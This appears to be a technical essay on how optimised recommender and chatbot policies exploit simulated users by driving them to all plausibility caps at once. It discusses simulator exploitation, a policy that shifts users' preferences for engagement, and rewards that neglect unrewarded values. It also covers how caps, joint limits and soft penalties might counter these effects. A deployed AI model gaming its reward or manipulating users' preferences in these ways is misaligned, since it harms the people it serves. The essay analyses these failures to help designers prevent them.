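# How optimised policies push simulated users to every plausibility limit at once

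## Simulated users and the limits placed on their behaviour

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person. When another system shows it something, such as a list of videos or a chat reply, it responds as a person might, with a click, a rating, an answer or a changed opinion. The other system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to show or say. Engineers use simulated users to train and test policies before real people encounter them. Much of the work concerns recommender systems, the software that fills a video feed or ranks the products in an online shop, and some concerns chatbots.

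Some simulated users are short sets of hand-written equations. Others are neural networks fitted to the logs of real customers, and some recent ones are language models given a character to play. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual parts of a simulated user in presenting a Google toolkit that lets researchers build their own. The user has a state, which may include interests, satisfaction and the time left in the session. A choice model uses that state and the slate (the short list of items on offer) to determine whether the user clicks. A transition model then updates the state based on what the user consumed, and the next round begins.

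The transition model matters most here because it lets a policy learn to change what the user likes. If a developer leaves it empty, the user never changes, and the policy can only learn what the user already likes.

### Why engineers do not simply use real people

Records of past behaviour, the obvious alternative to simulating users, show only how people responded to the items they happened to see, not how they would have responded to others. This matters because a policy optimised for long-term engagement will tend to show items that the old system, optimised for the short term, rarely showed.

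Live trials can fill that gap, but they have drawbacks. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists cost, delay and risk, and adds that showing a person one item changes the person, so nobody can test a second item on exactly the same state. The paper's system avoids this problem by holding one user's history fixed and drawing several candidate items from the policy. It then uses a frozen simulator to predict the user's likely reaction to each item, and these predictions become the reward. A recommender with only 1.7 billion parameters, trained on these rewards, matched or beat much larger language models at picking the item a user would prefer.

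Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and reward, strengthens the case for simulation because it needs an enormous number of trials. In *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) fitted artificial customers to hundreds of millions of records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao and trained a search policy on those simulated customers. In the real shop, that policy brought in over 2% more revenue than policies trained on the logs with ordinary supervised methods. Simulation has also spread in research on recommenders built around language-model agents. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of that research, found that the share of papers using an agent as a simulated user rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025, while the number of papers roughly tripled.

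How realistic simulated users need to be depends on how the policy will be used. Ie and colleagues say they are not trying to build a "perfect" simulator, and they do not expect anyone to deploy the policies learned in theirs. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that modelling users realistically is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and instead deliberately designs extreme users as probes. Neither approach does much to help a team that trains a policy on simulated users and then releases it to real ones, because the policy might learn from any error in the simulator.

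### Preferences that move, and a policy that moves them

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear worked example of a policy changing its users. It represents each user's preference and each item of content as a direction on a circle, an angle from 0° to 360°. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Users' initial preferences are centred around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

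The first of two rules sets the probability that a user picks an item. This probability is proportional to the item's share of the slate multiplied by e^(β cos θ), where θ is the angle between the item and the user's preference, and β measures how consistently the user picks what suits them. β varies around the circle, with a peak of 1 near 80° and another of 4 near 270°. At the lower peak, a user is about 2.7 times as likely to pick a perfectly matching item as an equally common item at right angles to their preference. At the higher peak, the ratio is about 55. Users there are predictable, so a recommender can keep them engaged with little waste.

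The second rule describes how preferences change. After each slate, the user expects future slates to resemble it, with extra weight on whatever was most common. The user scores each candidate preference by the engagement it would bring in that expected future, and drifts towards those that score well. Each update puts weight 0.9 on the present preference and 0.1 on the new one, so preferences change fairly slowly. But a recommender that keeps serving one kind of content leads users to expect more of it, and they gradually come to like it.

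With random slates, most users drifted towards the nearer peak at 80°. A myopic policy, which looks only at the next click, pushed them somewhat the other way. A policy trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement gathered them tightly around the far peak, about 140° from where they began. Total engagement over a run was 7.49 under the long-term policy, against 5.71 under the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues then scored the same chosen items by the preferences the users had started with. The myopic policy's total fell to 1.99 and the long-term policy's to −0.08.

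The study establishes a mechanism rather than measuring real platforms. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which an incentive to manipulate exists and a policy would act on it, and they expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways. Nobody told the policy to change users' preferences, but some preferences yielded more reward than others, the transition model made it possible to shift users towards them, and the optimised policy did so. The model gives users inertia but sets no hard limit on how far their preferences can move.

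### What a cap is for

A designer who worries about that kind of journey can forbid it with a cap. A cap is an upper limit on one measure of how the simulated user behaves or changes, such as minutes per visit or how far a belief can shift in a session.

Designers usually add a cap because they don't trust the simulator. A program fitted to ordinary behaviour gives reasonable answers for ordinary situations but may give absurd ones elsewhere, and optimising a policy for reward tends to push it into those other situations. Simulator exploitation means gaining reward from simulator errors that real people do not share. Shi and colleagues found in their artificial shop that a powerful learning algorithm could easily do well with the virtual customers and badly with the real ones. A cap limits the damage by preventing the policy from gaining reward from errors the simulator makes above the limit.

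A cap on a level limits a quantity's value at any moment, so that trust, for instance, never exceeds 100. A cap on a step limits how much the quantity can change in one exchange. A cap on a total limits how much can accumulate over a session or a month. Designers often use more than one kind because a user who obeys a step cap can still reach an extreme value through many permitted changes in the same direction.

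*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for emotionally difficult conversations, uses all of these limits. A language model plays, for example, a customer demanding a refund after the deadline, and the simulator tracks the customer's negative emotion and trust, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The simulator's instructions allow either number to move by at most 8 points in a turn, or 10 in rare cases, because a single nice line should not cause a large swing. Conversations in the training runs last at most eight turns, so neither number can move more than 64 points in an ordinary conversation, or 80 if every turn were exceptional.

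Some limits in *EIBench* are enforced more strictly than others. The update formula keeps the two levels between 0 and 100 by hard clipping, which replaces any value above a cap with the cap. The step limit is an instruction in a prompt, which a language model can disobey. The reward also has a ceiling. It averages progress on the two levels but stops counting once either reaches a value that the designers regard as a realistic success.

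A cap on a simulated user's behaviour affects the result only when the policy can reach it, and a policy can fall well short. Calming even a simulated angry person is hard. After training, the smaller of Zhu and colleagues' two models rose from −22.4 to +22.4, and the larger reached +28.7, on a scale where +100 would mean full success on both numbers in every scenario.

Recommender simulators have similar limits, though they are less visible. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes an environment, also available in RecSim, where a user has an interest in each of 20 topics, running from −1 to 1. The environment multiplies every change in an interest by 0.3 × (1 − |interest|). This factor is 0.15 at an interest of 0.5, 0.03 at 0.9, and zero at either end, so interests slow gradually as they near a limit instead of stopping abruptly. Each session also has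 a budget of 200 units of time. A document takes 4 units, less a bonus for quality, so a good enough policy can greatly increase the number of documents a user reads within the budget. A user who reads documents of quality zero gets through 50 of them. If every document had a quality of 3, the average for the best topic, each would take about 0.8 units and the user could read roughly 240.

*RLVER* (2025), a method for training empathetic chatbots, gives the simulated user a single emotion score between 0 and 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100, so it is highest when the score reaches its cap.

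### Where the number comes from

Most of these limits come from the definition of a scale or from someone's judgement. An interest value cannot go above 1 because 1 means "fully interested". The limit of eight points a turn is based on a designer's sense of how quickly people calm down.

Where human logs exist, a designer can use percentiles to set the caps in a more principled way. For each quantity, the designer finds the value that 95% of the recorded human values fall below and makes that the cap. Every cap then has a plain meaning (one person in twenty goes higher), and a reviewer can check it. The designer can also set the caps one at a time, without modelling how the quantities relate to each other, but ignoring those relationships leads to the problem described in the rest of the argument.

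Published examples of percentile caps on a simulated user are hard to find. The closest example is in *Virtual-Taobao*, which restricts the policy's actions instead of the customer's behaviour. Shi and colleagues noticed that most of the search engine's past actions were vectors of small magnitude, so they reduced the reward for any action above a set magnitude, with larger reductions for larger actions. In live tests, the policy trained with this restriction consistently produced more sales than the one trained without it. A limit based on historical behaviour can therefore improve live results, at least when it applies to a single quantity.

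### A reader with ten measured quantities

For example, the designer of a simulated news site reader might measure ten things: session length, visits per week, articles opened, share of articles finished, average rating, comments, shares, clicks on suggested links, trust in the site, and movement of one belief towards what the site publishes. These come in different units, so the designer converts each into standard deviations from the human average. A value of 0 is the human average, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

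The designer caps every quantity at 1.645 standard deviations above its mean, because 95% of values in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lie below that point. If human sessions average 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, for example, the simulated reader can stay for at most about 20 minutes. Assuming a normal distribution keeps the arithmetic simple, but real session lengths have a long tail of very long visits, so a careful designer would read the 95th percentile straight from the data.

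The policy's reward is the sum of the ten values. An average reader gives a reward of 0, and the highest reward any permitted reader can give is 10 × 1.645 = 16.45. A plain sum is a simplification, but it is similar to the reward that Li and colleagues define, which is a weighted sum of several simulated signals, such as likes and ratings. Their experiments used only one predicted rating.

A policy that maximises the sum gains by raising any quantity still below its cap, unless doing so lowers the rest of the sum by more. If it can, it will therefore push all ten to saturation, meaning at or almost at their caps, so that every limit binds at once. The simulated reader breaks no cap, but the site's staff would never meet a person who is at the 95th percentile in all ten respects together.

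No published experiment seems to have trained a policy against a simulated user with several behavioural limits and counted how many the user reaches. The evidence that optimised policies push simulated users to every limit at once is indirect, and comes from optimisation theory, control engineering, financial stress testing and research on simulators.

Designers have three remedies. Joint limits restrict combinations of quantities as well as each quantity alone. Soft penalties replace hard clipping and deduct more from the reward as the reader's behaviour becomes less plausible. Randomised or hidden limits prevent the policy from exploiting a fixed, known boundary.

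## Why a reward-maximising policy ends up at the caps

The news reader's reward, R = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀, has no term that involves two quantities, and each cap applies to only one quantity. The problem therefore splits into ten separate ones, each solved by raising x to its cap. Only the reader at the corner, where all ten quantities are at their caps, earns the maximum reward of 16.45.

A reader with every quantity at its cap has a higher total than any other reader, because raising a quantity that is below its cap increases the total without lowering any other quantity. For example, a reader with nine quantities at their caps and visits per week at 1.2 has a total of 16.005, and raising visits to the cap adds 0.445.

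A reward-maximising policy ends up at every cap as long as it can raise each quantity without changing the others, and doing so always raises the reward. The weights only have to be positive. If a designer gives session length a weight of 5 and comments a weight of 0.01, the reader who earns the highest reward still comments as much as the cap allows, because each extra comment adds a little reward. The reward doesn't have to be linear either. Each extra minute can add less than the one before, as long as the last minute under the cap still adds to the reward.

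A negative weight pushes a quantity to its lower limit instead. Ten quantities, each with a lower and an upper limit, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of limits, and a linear reward always has a maximum at one of them. So does a reward that curves upwards, where each extra unit adds more reward than the last.

### What a cap is worth

In optimisation theory, the shadow price of a cap is how much the best attainable reward rises, per unit of loosening, when the designer loosens the cap slightly. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives the example of a firm that makes several goods from fixed stocks of raw materials. The shadow price of a material is what the firm would pay for one more unit. If some of the material is left over, its shadow price is zero.

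For a smooth reward R and separate caps c₁, c₂ and so on, the best permitted user satisfies three conditions for every quantity i (leaving aside lower limits, which add a similar term):

∂R/∂xᵢ = λᵢ,  λᵢ ≥ 0,  λᵢ(cᵢ − xᵢ) = 0

Here ∂R/∂xᵢ is the extra reward from a slight rise in xᵢ, and λᵢ is the shadow price of its cap. A product is zero only if one of its factors is, so either λᵢ is zero or xᵢ is at its cap. If λᵢ is positive, xᵢ must therefore be at its cap. But xᵢ can also be at its cap when λᵢ is zero, if the reward happens to peak exactly there.

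In the reader's case, every shadow price is 1. Loosening the session cap by 0.1 standard deviations (half a minute) raises the best total from 16.45 to 16.55. Tripling the weight on session length would triple its shadow price without changing where the optimum lies, because session length is already at its cap. A designer can estimate a shadow price without calculus by loosening one cap, retraining the policy and comparing the rewards.

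These conditions concern only small changes. If the reward has several peaks, the conditions can hold at a point that is not the best one, and a policy can settle there.

### Many small pushes in the same direction

A cap at the 95th percentile is moderate, but ten moderate moves add up to an extreme total at the corner. The same arithmetic applies to adversarial examples in image classification, which are inputs altered slightly in just the way that makes a classifier get them wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that simple addition is enough to explain such errors.

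A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If each input can change by at most ε, the output rises most when every input moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The output then rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With the same limit on each input, the effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs. An image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, can shift the output by 196 times the average size of a weight.

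Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction raised the error rate to 99%. Random noise of the same size has an expected effect of zero on a linear model, because the pushes up and down cancel.

For the news reader, ε is 1.645, m is 1 and n is 10. Measuring more quantities to constrain the user more tightly has the opposite effect if the reward counts them too. With twenty quantities under the same caps, the best total is 32.9. Most real readers are high on some quantities and low on others, so their values partly cancel in the sum, whereas the policy pushes all the quantities in the same direction.

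The comparison is imperfect because Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the harmful change from a formula, so no policy had to discover it by trial. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that networks are significantly more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in random ones. This is a serious objection to Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of why deep networks fail, but the arithmetic is still exact for a plain sum.

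### Policies that act over time

A policy changes the reader's ten numbers only indirectly, by choosing what to show each day. Optimal control is the branch of mathematics that deals with such problems, and one of its main tools is Pontryagin's maximum principle. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) uses this principle to explain why trained robot controllers so often run their motors at full power in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control.

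The model has a state s and an action a. For a robot, the state is its positions and speeds. For a simulated user, it would include things like trust and interests. The action can take any value from −1 to 1. The state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where f(s) is the rate without any action and g(s) is how strongly the action changes it. The policy maximises the total over time of r(s) − c(a), the reward for the state minus a penalty for the action.

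The principle adds a quantity p, the costate, which is the value at each moment of having slightly more of each part of the state, given everything still to come. It works like a shadow price that changes over time. Multiplying p by g gives a single number, q, the long-run benefit of pushing the action up a little now. At every moment the best action is the one that maximises

q × a − c(a)

Because q already accounts for the action's future effects, the best a depends only on q and the cost. With no cost, the expression is linear in a, so the best action is 1 when q is positive and −1 when q is negative. If the cost is the absolute value of a, the best action is 1 when q is above 1, −1 when q is below −1, and 0 in between. If the cost is a², the best action is q/2, capped at −1 and 1.

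| Cost of acting | Best action at q = 0.4 | q = 0.9 | q = 1.5 | q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute value of a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a² | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1 |

A quadratic cost usually gives intermediate actions, then, but a strong enough incentive still takes the action to its limit.

The result depends on assumptions that a simulated user might not meet. An action's effect must be proportional to its size. If a feed with twice as much sensational material changes the reader less than twice as fast, a middle value can be best even with no penalty on actions. The principle also does not determine the action when q stays at exactly zero for a while, which control theorists call a singular arc. It applies to continuous time, and Seyde and colleagues say that it does not carry over directly to simulators that move in steps. They found the steps in their robot tasks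 short enough for a good approximation, but the steps in an eight-turn conversation are much coarser.

### What trained controllers do

To test whether learning algorithms produce this behaviour, Seyde and colleagues trained policies on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies that includes a walker, a dog and a humanoid. They used four quite different reinforcement learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2). These normally draw each action from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which allows any value between the limits. They also trained versions that could choose only the minimum or the maximum for each part of the action.

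The versions with only two settings did about as well on most tasks, but worse where the reward included a penalty for effort. In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The two-setting policy did this, but it kept pushing at full strength once the pole was balanced and so kept incurring the penalty.

Ordinary Gaussian policies also drifted to the extremes, even though they could choose anything in between. This is more telling than the previous result, which shows only that extremes are good enough. Over 1,000 steps, policies trained with MPO consistently chose extreme actions, most clearly on the walker, on a four-legged robot and on a finger that spins an object. On the cart, they pushed hard to swing the pole up, then barely pushed at all. The researchers also trained new policies to copy the trained Gaussian ones. Copies limited to two settings did about as well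 as unrestricted copies on every task but the humanoid, so the originals' in-between actions can't have mattered much on the other tasks.

*Solving Continuous Control via Q-learning*, a later paper by Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022), supports this. Their algorithm used only extreme actions and matched leading methods on tasks with up to 38 separate controls. It scores each control separately and averages the scores, so choosing the best setting for each control gives the best action overall. The news reader's problem splits into ten separate problems for the same reason.

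A follow-up paper, *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024), found that extreme settings worked poorly when the policy controlled the velocity of a robot arm, and performance became good only once the policy had moved on to finer settings. Extreme settings cause less trouble when the policy controls acceleration, because the body's inertia smooths out the jolts. If a simulated reader's trust changes slowly, it would smooth out abrupt changes in a feed in much the same way, but clicks would not, because they respond at once.

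The strongest reason for caution is that saturation can come from the learning method rather than the reward. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PPO policies to make a simulated body with 80 muscles walk. With the usual Gaussian distribution and hard clipping, 89% of the muscle commands were within 5% of a limit. With a Beta distribution, which never leaves the permitted range, the figure was 15%, and the policy earned slightly more reward.

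Part of the explanation is the entropy bonus, a small extra reward that many algorithms give for keeping actions varied. PPO programs often calculate it before squeezing the action into its permitted range, so the bonus does nothing to stop the average action from drifting far outside that range. In a version that squeezed actions smoothly instead of clipping them, He and colleagues found 71% of commands near a limit with the usual bonus, 30% with no bonus and 19% when they calculated the bonus on the squeezed action. The policy trained with the usual bonus earned the least reward of the three.

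Calculating the bonus that way does not always keep actions away from the limits. SAC does this by default, yet *Beyond Distributions* (2025) found 46.4% of the samples from a trained SAC policy within about 3% of a limit. Results can also vary widely between methods. In a humanoid maze task, *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports near-limit rates of 0.7% for its own method and 92.3% for the comparison method. Finding a policy at its limits is therefore weak evidence that the reward required it to be there. A designer would need to try another algorithm, or at least another action distribution, before blaming the reward.

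### Caps on actions and caps on users

All these robot experiments limit the policy's actions, while the caps on a simulated user limit how the user responds. Extreme actions can still produce a moderate user. For example, a feed that swings between two opposite slants might leave the reader's belief in the middle. Moderate actions can also hold a user at an extreme.

For the opposite case, suppose that the reader's trust loses a tenth of its height above the human average each day, and that the policy's strongest push adds 0.5 standard deviations. Starting from the average, three days of full pushes raise trust to 0.5, 0.95 and then about 1.36, and on the fourth day it reaches the cap of 1.645. After that, the policy only has to replace the 0.16 that trust loses each day, which takes about a third of a full push, so trust stays at its cap while the action stays below its own.

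Control theory treats such limits as state constraints. *Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Infinite Horizon Optimal Control Problems with Bounded Processes* (2020) sets out a version of the maximum principle in which each state constraint has its own multiplier that can be nonzero only when the state is on the limit. *Singular versus boundary arcs for aircraft trajectory optimization in climbing phase* (2022) applies the same condition to a climbing aircraft, whose best path can include boundary arcs, which are stretches along a limit. The reader's days at the trust cap are also a boundary arc.

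How the simulator enforces a cap affects what the policy does when it reaches it. If the rules forbid the policy to exceed the cap, it has to push less hard. Under hard clipping, it can keep pushing at full strength, because the simulator discards the excess without penalising the policy.

Hard clipping also makes it easier to reach the corner, where all ten quantities are at their caps. Suppose the site can change only how exciting its headlines are, and more exciting headlines raise all ten quantities at different speeds. A policy that must keep every quantity within its cap has to stop when the first one reaches its cap, with the other nine still below theirs. Under hard clipping, the simulator holds each quantity at its cap once it gets there, so the policy can bring all ten to their caps just by making the headlines more exciting.

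The timing of the reward also affects whether a policy gains by reaching the caps early. In *RLVER* only the final emotion score counts, so a policy gains nothing by reaching the cap before the end. If the news site's policy is rewarded with the sum every day, it does better the sooner its reader reaches the corner, and the reader would spend most of the run there.

### When the policy stops short of the corner

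A cap has no effect if the reward peaks below it. Suppose the designer decides that the ideal session is 17 minutes, one standard deviation above the average, and lowers the reward for shorter or longer sessions. The reader who earns the highest reward then stays for 17 minutes, and removing the session cap would change nothing. But the other nine quantities still go to their caps, so setting a sensible target for one quantity isn't enough to produce a realistic reader.

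A reward can also level off without falling, as the one in *EIBench* does once a customer is calm or trusting enough. Going further doesn't change the reward, so the policy may overshoot on calm if the same replies also build trust, or the reverse.

Trade-offs between quantities are probably the most common obstacle. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. All four share a budget that limits the sum of their squares to 100. The designer values the sum of all four but rewards the policy only for revenue and engagement quality.

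If no value can fall below zero, the policy's best choice is about 7.1 for each of the two rewarded attributes and zero for the others. The four values then add up to 14.1, whereas four equal values of 5 would add up to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version. If the reward rises with every attribute it includes, and the optimisation converges to a point, then every attribute the reward leaves out is at its lower limit there. The proof resembles the argument for the news reader, since any budget left in an unrewarded attribute could be moved to a rewarded one. A shared budget can therefore keep the rewarded attributes below their caps, but it drives the unrewarded ones to their lower limits.

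A rewarded quantity can also reach its cap under a budget. Suppose comments and articles opened compete for the reader's time, so their sum cannot exceed 2 standard deviations. If comments carry the larger weight, the reader with the highest reward has comments at the cap of 1.645 and articles opened at 0.355.

Sometimes the same action raises one measure and lowers another. If each sensational headline raises clicks by one unit and lowers trust by half a unit, the plain sum still rises with every extra headline. The policy keeps adding them until clicks reach their cap, by which point trust is well below average. The simulated reader is then far from the corner where every measure is at its cap, but a designer who watched only the caps would miss the damage to trust.

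A policy may also be unable to move the user far enough to reach a cap. Under the ordinary step limit in *EIBench*, a customer whose trust begins at 20 can finish no higher than 84 after eight turns, so raising the ceiling of 100 would not increase the reward. The cap is also out of reach when a simulated user hardly reacts to what the policy shows. To reach several caps at once, the policy must be able to raise all the quantities in the same period. A policy that must spend every session repairing trust will have little time left to raise comments.

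Finally, the policy may not be good enough at maximising. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimisation strength by a number k and makes the probability of each outcome proportional to e^(k × value). In its one-dimensional example, the probabilities jump around while k is small, but as k grows, all the probability gathers at the highest point of whatever the system is maximising.

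The same formula can be applied to the news reader if each of the ten quantities varies independently between 0 and its cap of 1.645. Each quantity then averages 1.04 at k = 1, 1.545 at k = 10 and 1.635 at k = 100. The chance that all ten are within 0.1 of their caps at once is less than one in a billion at k = 1. It is still only about 1% at k = 10, even though the averages are already close to the caps, but it is above 99.9% at k = 100.

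A policy can learn to act near the caps even when its learning signal weakens there. SAC squeezes its actions into range with a curve that flattens near the limits, which reduces the signal to 19% of its strength at nine-tenths of the limit and 2% at ninety-nine hundredths. Yet *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) found that ordinary SAC came within a few percent of a hand-tuned bang-bang controller on a task that called for one. Strengthening the signal near the limits did not help, because the policy either stuck at a limit without switching or learned erratically. If a policy stays below the caps early in training, a designer therefore can't count on it staying below them as it improves.

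## Why values that are each plausible can be implausible together

One real reader in twenty exceeds the session-length cap, and the same is true of each of the other nine caps. How many exceed all ten depends on how the quantities are related. If they are independent, the ten chances multiply to 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion, so even if everyone on Earth read the site, almost certainly no one would exceed all ten.

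Real quantities are rarely independent. Someone who visits every day probably also opens more articles and comments more often. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It ranges from −1, when one always falls as the other rises, to 1, when they move in step. The calculation is simplest when all ten quantities follow bell curves and every pair has the same correlation, r.

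Bankers do this calculation for loans to find the chance that every borrower defaults at once. For n borrowers who each default with probability p, Palaisti (2026) proves in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* that this chance is pⁿ at zero correlation and rises steadily with the correlation. The same holds for readers going over their caps, because a bell curve is symmetrical. At a correlation of 0.2, about 1 reader in 1.4 million is over all ten caps. At 0.5, it is about 1 in 3,000, so a site with a million readers would have more than 300 such readers.

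### How far the corner is from the average reader

The Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure of how unusual a combination of values is. It is the distance from the average, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for the correlations between quantities. If x is the list of a reader's ten values and C is the table of correlations, the squared distance is

D² = xᵀ C⁻¹ x

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. At the corner every value is the same number, z = 1.645, so D² is z² times the sum of all the entries in C⁻¹. When every pair has correlation r, each row of C⁻¹ adds up to 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), as *Statistical moments, risk weighting and percentiles of a loss distribution* (2026) derives for a portfolio of similar loans. There are n rows, which gives

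D² = n z² / (1 + (n − 1) r)

Calculating D from the reward gives the same answer and is more intuitive. Among real readers, the sum of the ten values has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(n(1 + (n − 1)r)). The sum at the corner is 16.45, and D is how many standard deviations that is from 0. If the quantities are independent, the standard deviation is 3.16, so the corner is 5.2 standard deviations out. If their correlation is 0.5, high values tend to occur together, so totals vary much more from reader to reader. The standard deviation is then 7.42, and the corner is only 2.2 standard deviations out.

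A designer can judge whether a given D² is large by comparing it with the squared distances of real people. If the ten quantities are jointly normal, those squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Their average is then 10, and only 5% of people exceed 18.3.

| Correlation between each pair | Squared distance of the corner | Real readers farther out than the corner | Real readers over all ten caps |
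|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 271 | fewer than 1 in 10⁵¹ | fewer than 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 0 | 27.1 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 0.2 | 9.7 | 47% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 90% | 1 in 3,000 |

The last two columns differ so much because people can be unusual in many ways. With independent quantities, 1 reader in 390 is farther from the average than the corner, measured by Mahalanobis distance, but nearly all of these readers have some high values and some low ones. At a correlation of 0.5, nine readers in ten are farther from the average than the corner, because each has some mismatch between quantities that usually go together and the corner has none. Few readers are over all ten caps even then, but a reader at the corner looks like an ordinary heavy user. A limit on Mahalanobis distance, which a designer might add as a joint limit, would not exclude that reader.

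When the quantities have a strong positive correlation, a reader who is high on some and low on others is implausible. One example is a reader with five quantities at 1.645 and the other five at −1.645, who perhaps visits constantly but hardly opens an article. The squared distance is then n z²/(1 − r), which is 54.1 at a correlation of 0.5. Fewer than one reader in 10 million has a squared distance that large. The ten caps would also permit this reader, since they limit only high values.

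### When quantities compete for time

Reaching every limit at once is close to impossible when the quantities trade off against each other. For example, if readers have about the same amount of time for the site and differ mainly in how they spend it, the quantities are negatively correlated.

For ten quantities, even a correlation of −0.1 between every pair is nearly as negative as possible. *Likelihood Geometry of Correlation Models* (2020) shows that a correlation shared by every pair must be above −1/(n − 1), which is −0.111 when n is 10. At exactly that value, every reader would have the same total, as if dividing a fixed budget among the ten quantities. At −0.1, the totals vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the corner's total of 16.45 is more than 16 standard deviations above average.

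The number of caps also matters. With only two quantities, 1 reader in 400 is over both caps if the quantities are independent, 1 in 82 if their correlation is 0.5, and 1 in 630 if it is −0.1. The squared distances are 5.4, 3.6 and 6.0 respectively, and between 5% and 16% of readers are farther out than these distances. The site's staff could expect to meet a reader who is over both caps.

Each additional independent cap makes the corner 20 times rarer. But when the quantities are positively correlated, the corner's squared distance never exceeds z²/r, or 5.4 at a correlation of 0.5, while the average person's squared distance keeps growing as the designer adds quantities. Ten caps on versions of the same habit therefore produce a much less unusual corner than ten caps on unrelated habits.

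### What a single correlation leaves out

Real readers don't follow bell curves exactly, and the chance that a reader is over every cap at once depends heavily on the tails. Suppose 1% of a site's readers are enthusiasts who each have a 90% chance of going over any given cap, independently of the other caps. If 5% of all readers are over each cap, then everyone else must have about a 4.1% chance of going over it. About 1 reader in 290 is then over all ten caps, and almost all of these readers are enthusiasts. That is more than ten times as many as under bell curves with a correlation of 0.5.

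A designer who recorded only whether each reader was over each cap would not predict how many readers are at the corner. In the example with enthusiasts, the correlation between going over one cap and going over another is 0.15. For bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, Palaisti's formula gives a corresponding figure of 0.20. Yet the population with enthusiasts has far more readers at the corner. Designers with enough data should therefore count how many people are high on several quantities at once before they rely on a formula.

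Correlations in logs mostly reflect differences between people, such as some being keener than others. A policy depends instead on the quantities rising together when it pushes the same person. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a chatbot platform gave some users a chatbot with a more relational persona for 18 days. In the first six days, the persona raised the number of sessions by 3.4%, the number of chat rounds by 16.2% and total time by 9.3%. In the last six days, it raised sessions by 30.4% and chat rounds by 47.9%, but total time by only 2.6%.

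People came back more often and wrote more without spending much more time, as you would expect if their time were limited. The evidence is thin, because these are average effects of one change on one platform, and the growth in the effect on sessions was significant only at the 10% level. But a simulator that had learned from logs that more sessions usually come with more time would probably have predicted a larger rise in time.

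### Small steps that add up, or fade

Changes that are each plausible can also add up to an implausible change over time. Suppose the simulator lets the reader's belief move by at most 0.02 per session, on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that always pushes the belief in the same direction can move it from one end of the scale to the other in 50 sessions without exceeding that limit.

This assumes that every step lasts. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, each session leaves the reader with 0.9 times the previous shift, plus 0.02. The shift is 0.13 after ten sessions and 0.199 after fifty. It never passes 0.2, because at that level the loss between sessions equals the gain from one session. In general, the shift levels off at the step divided by the fraction that fades. After fifty sessions, a simulator that leaves out fading would overstate the policy's influence fivefold.

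Fading also limits how many quantities a policy can hold at their caps at once. In the earlier example, trust lost a tenth of its height each day, and keeping it at its cap took about a third of a full push. If the other quantities faded at the same rate and the policy had one full push a day to divide among them all, it could hold at most three at their caps. This limit would not apply to a feed that raises several quantities with the same push.

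Experiments with chatbots give some idea of how much of a persuasive effect realistically lasts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for British policy proposals in conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. They surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months later (median 10). Among those who answered, the AI's effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9, or about 14% of the original effect. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month.

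Effects on support for political candidates are smaller but seem to fade at a similar rate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot promoting Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points towards Harris. Roughly a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research.

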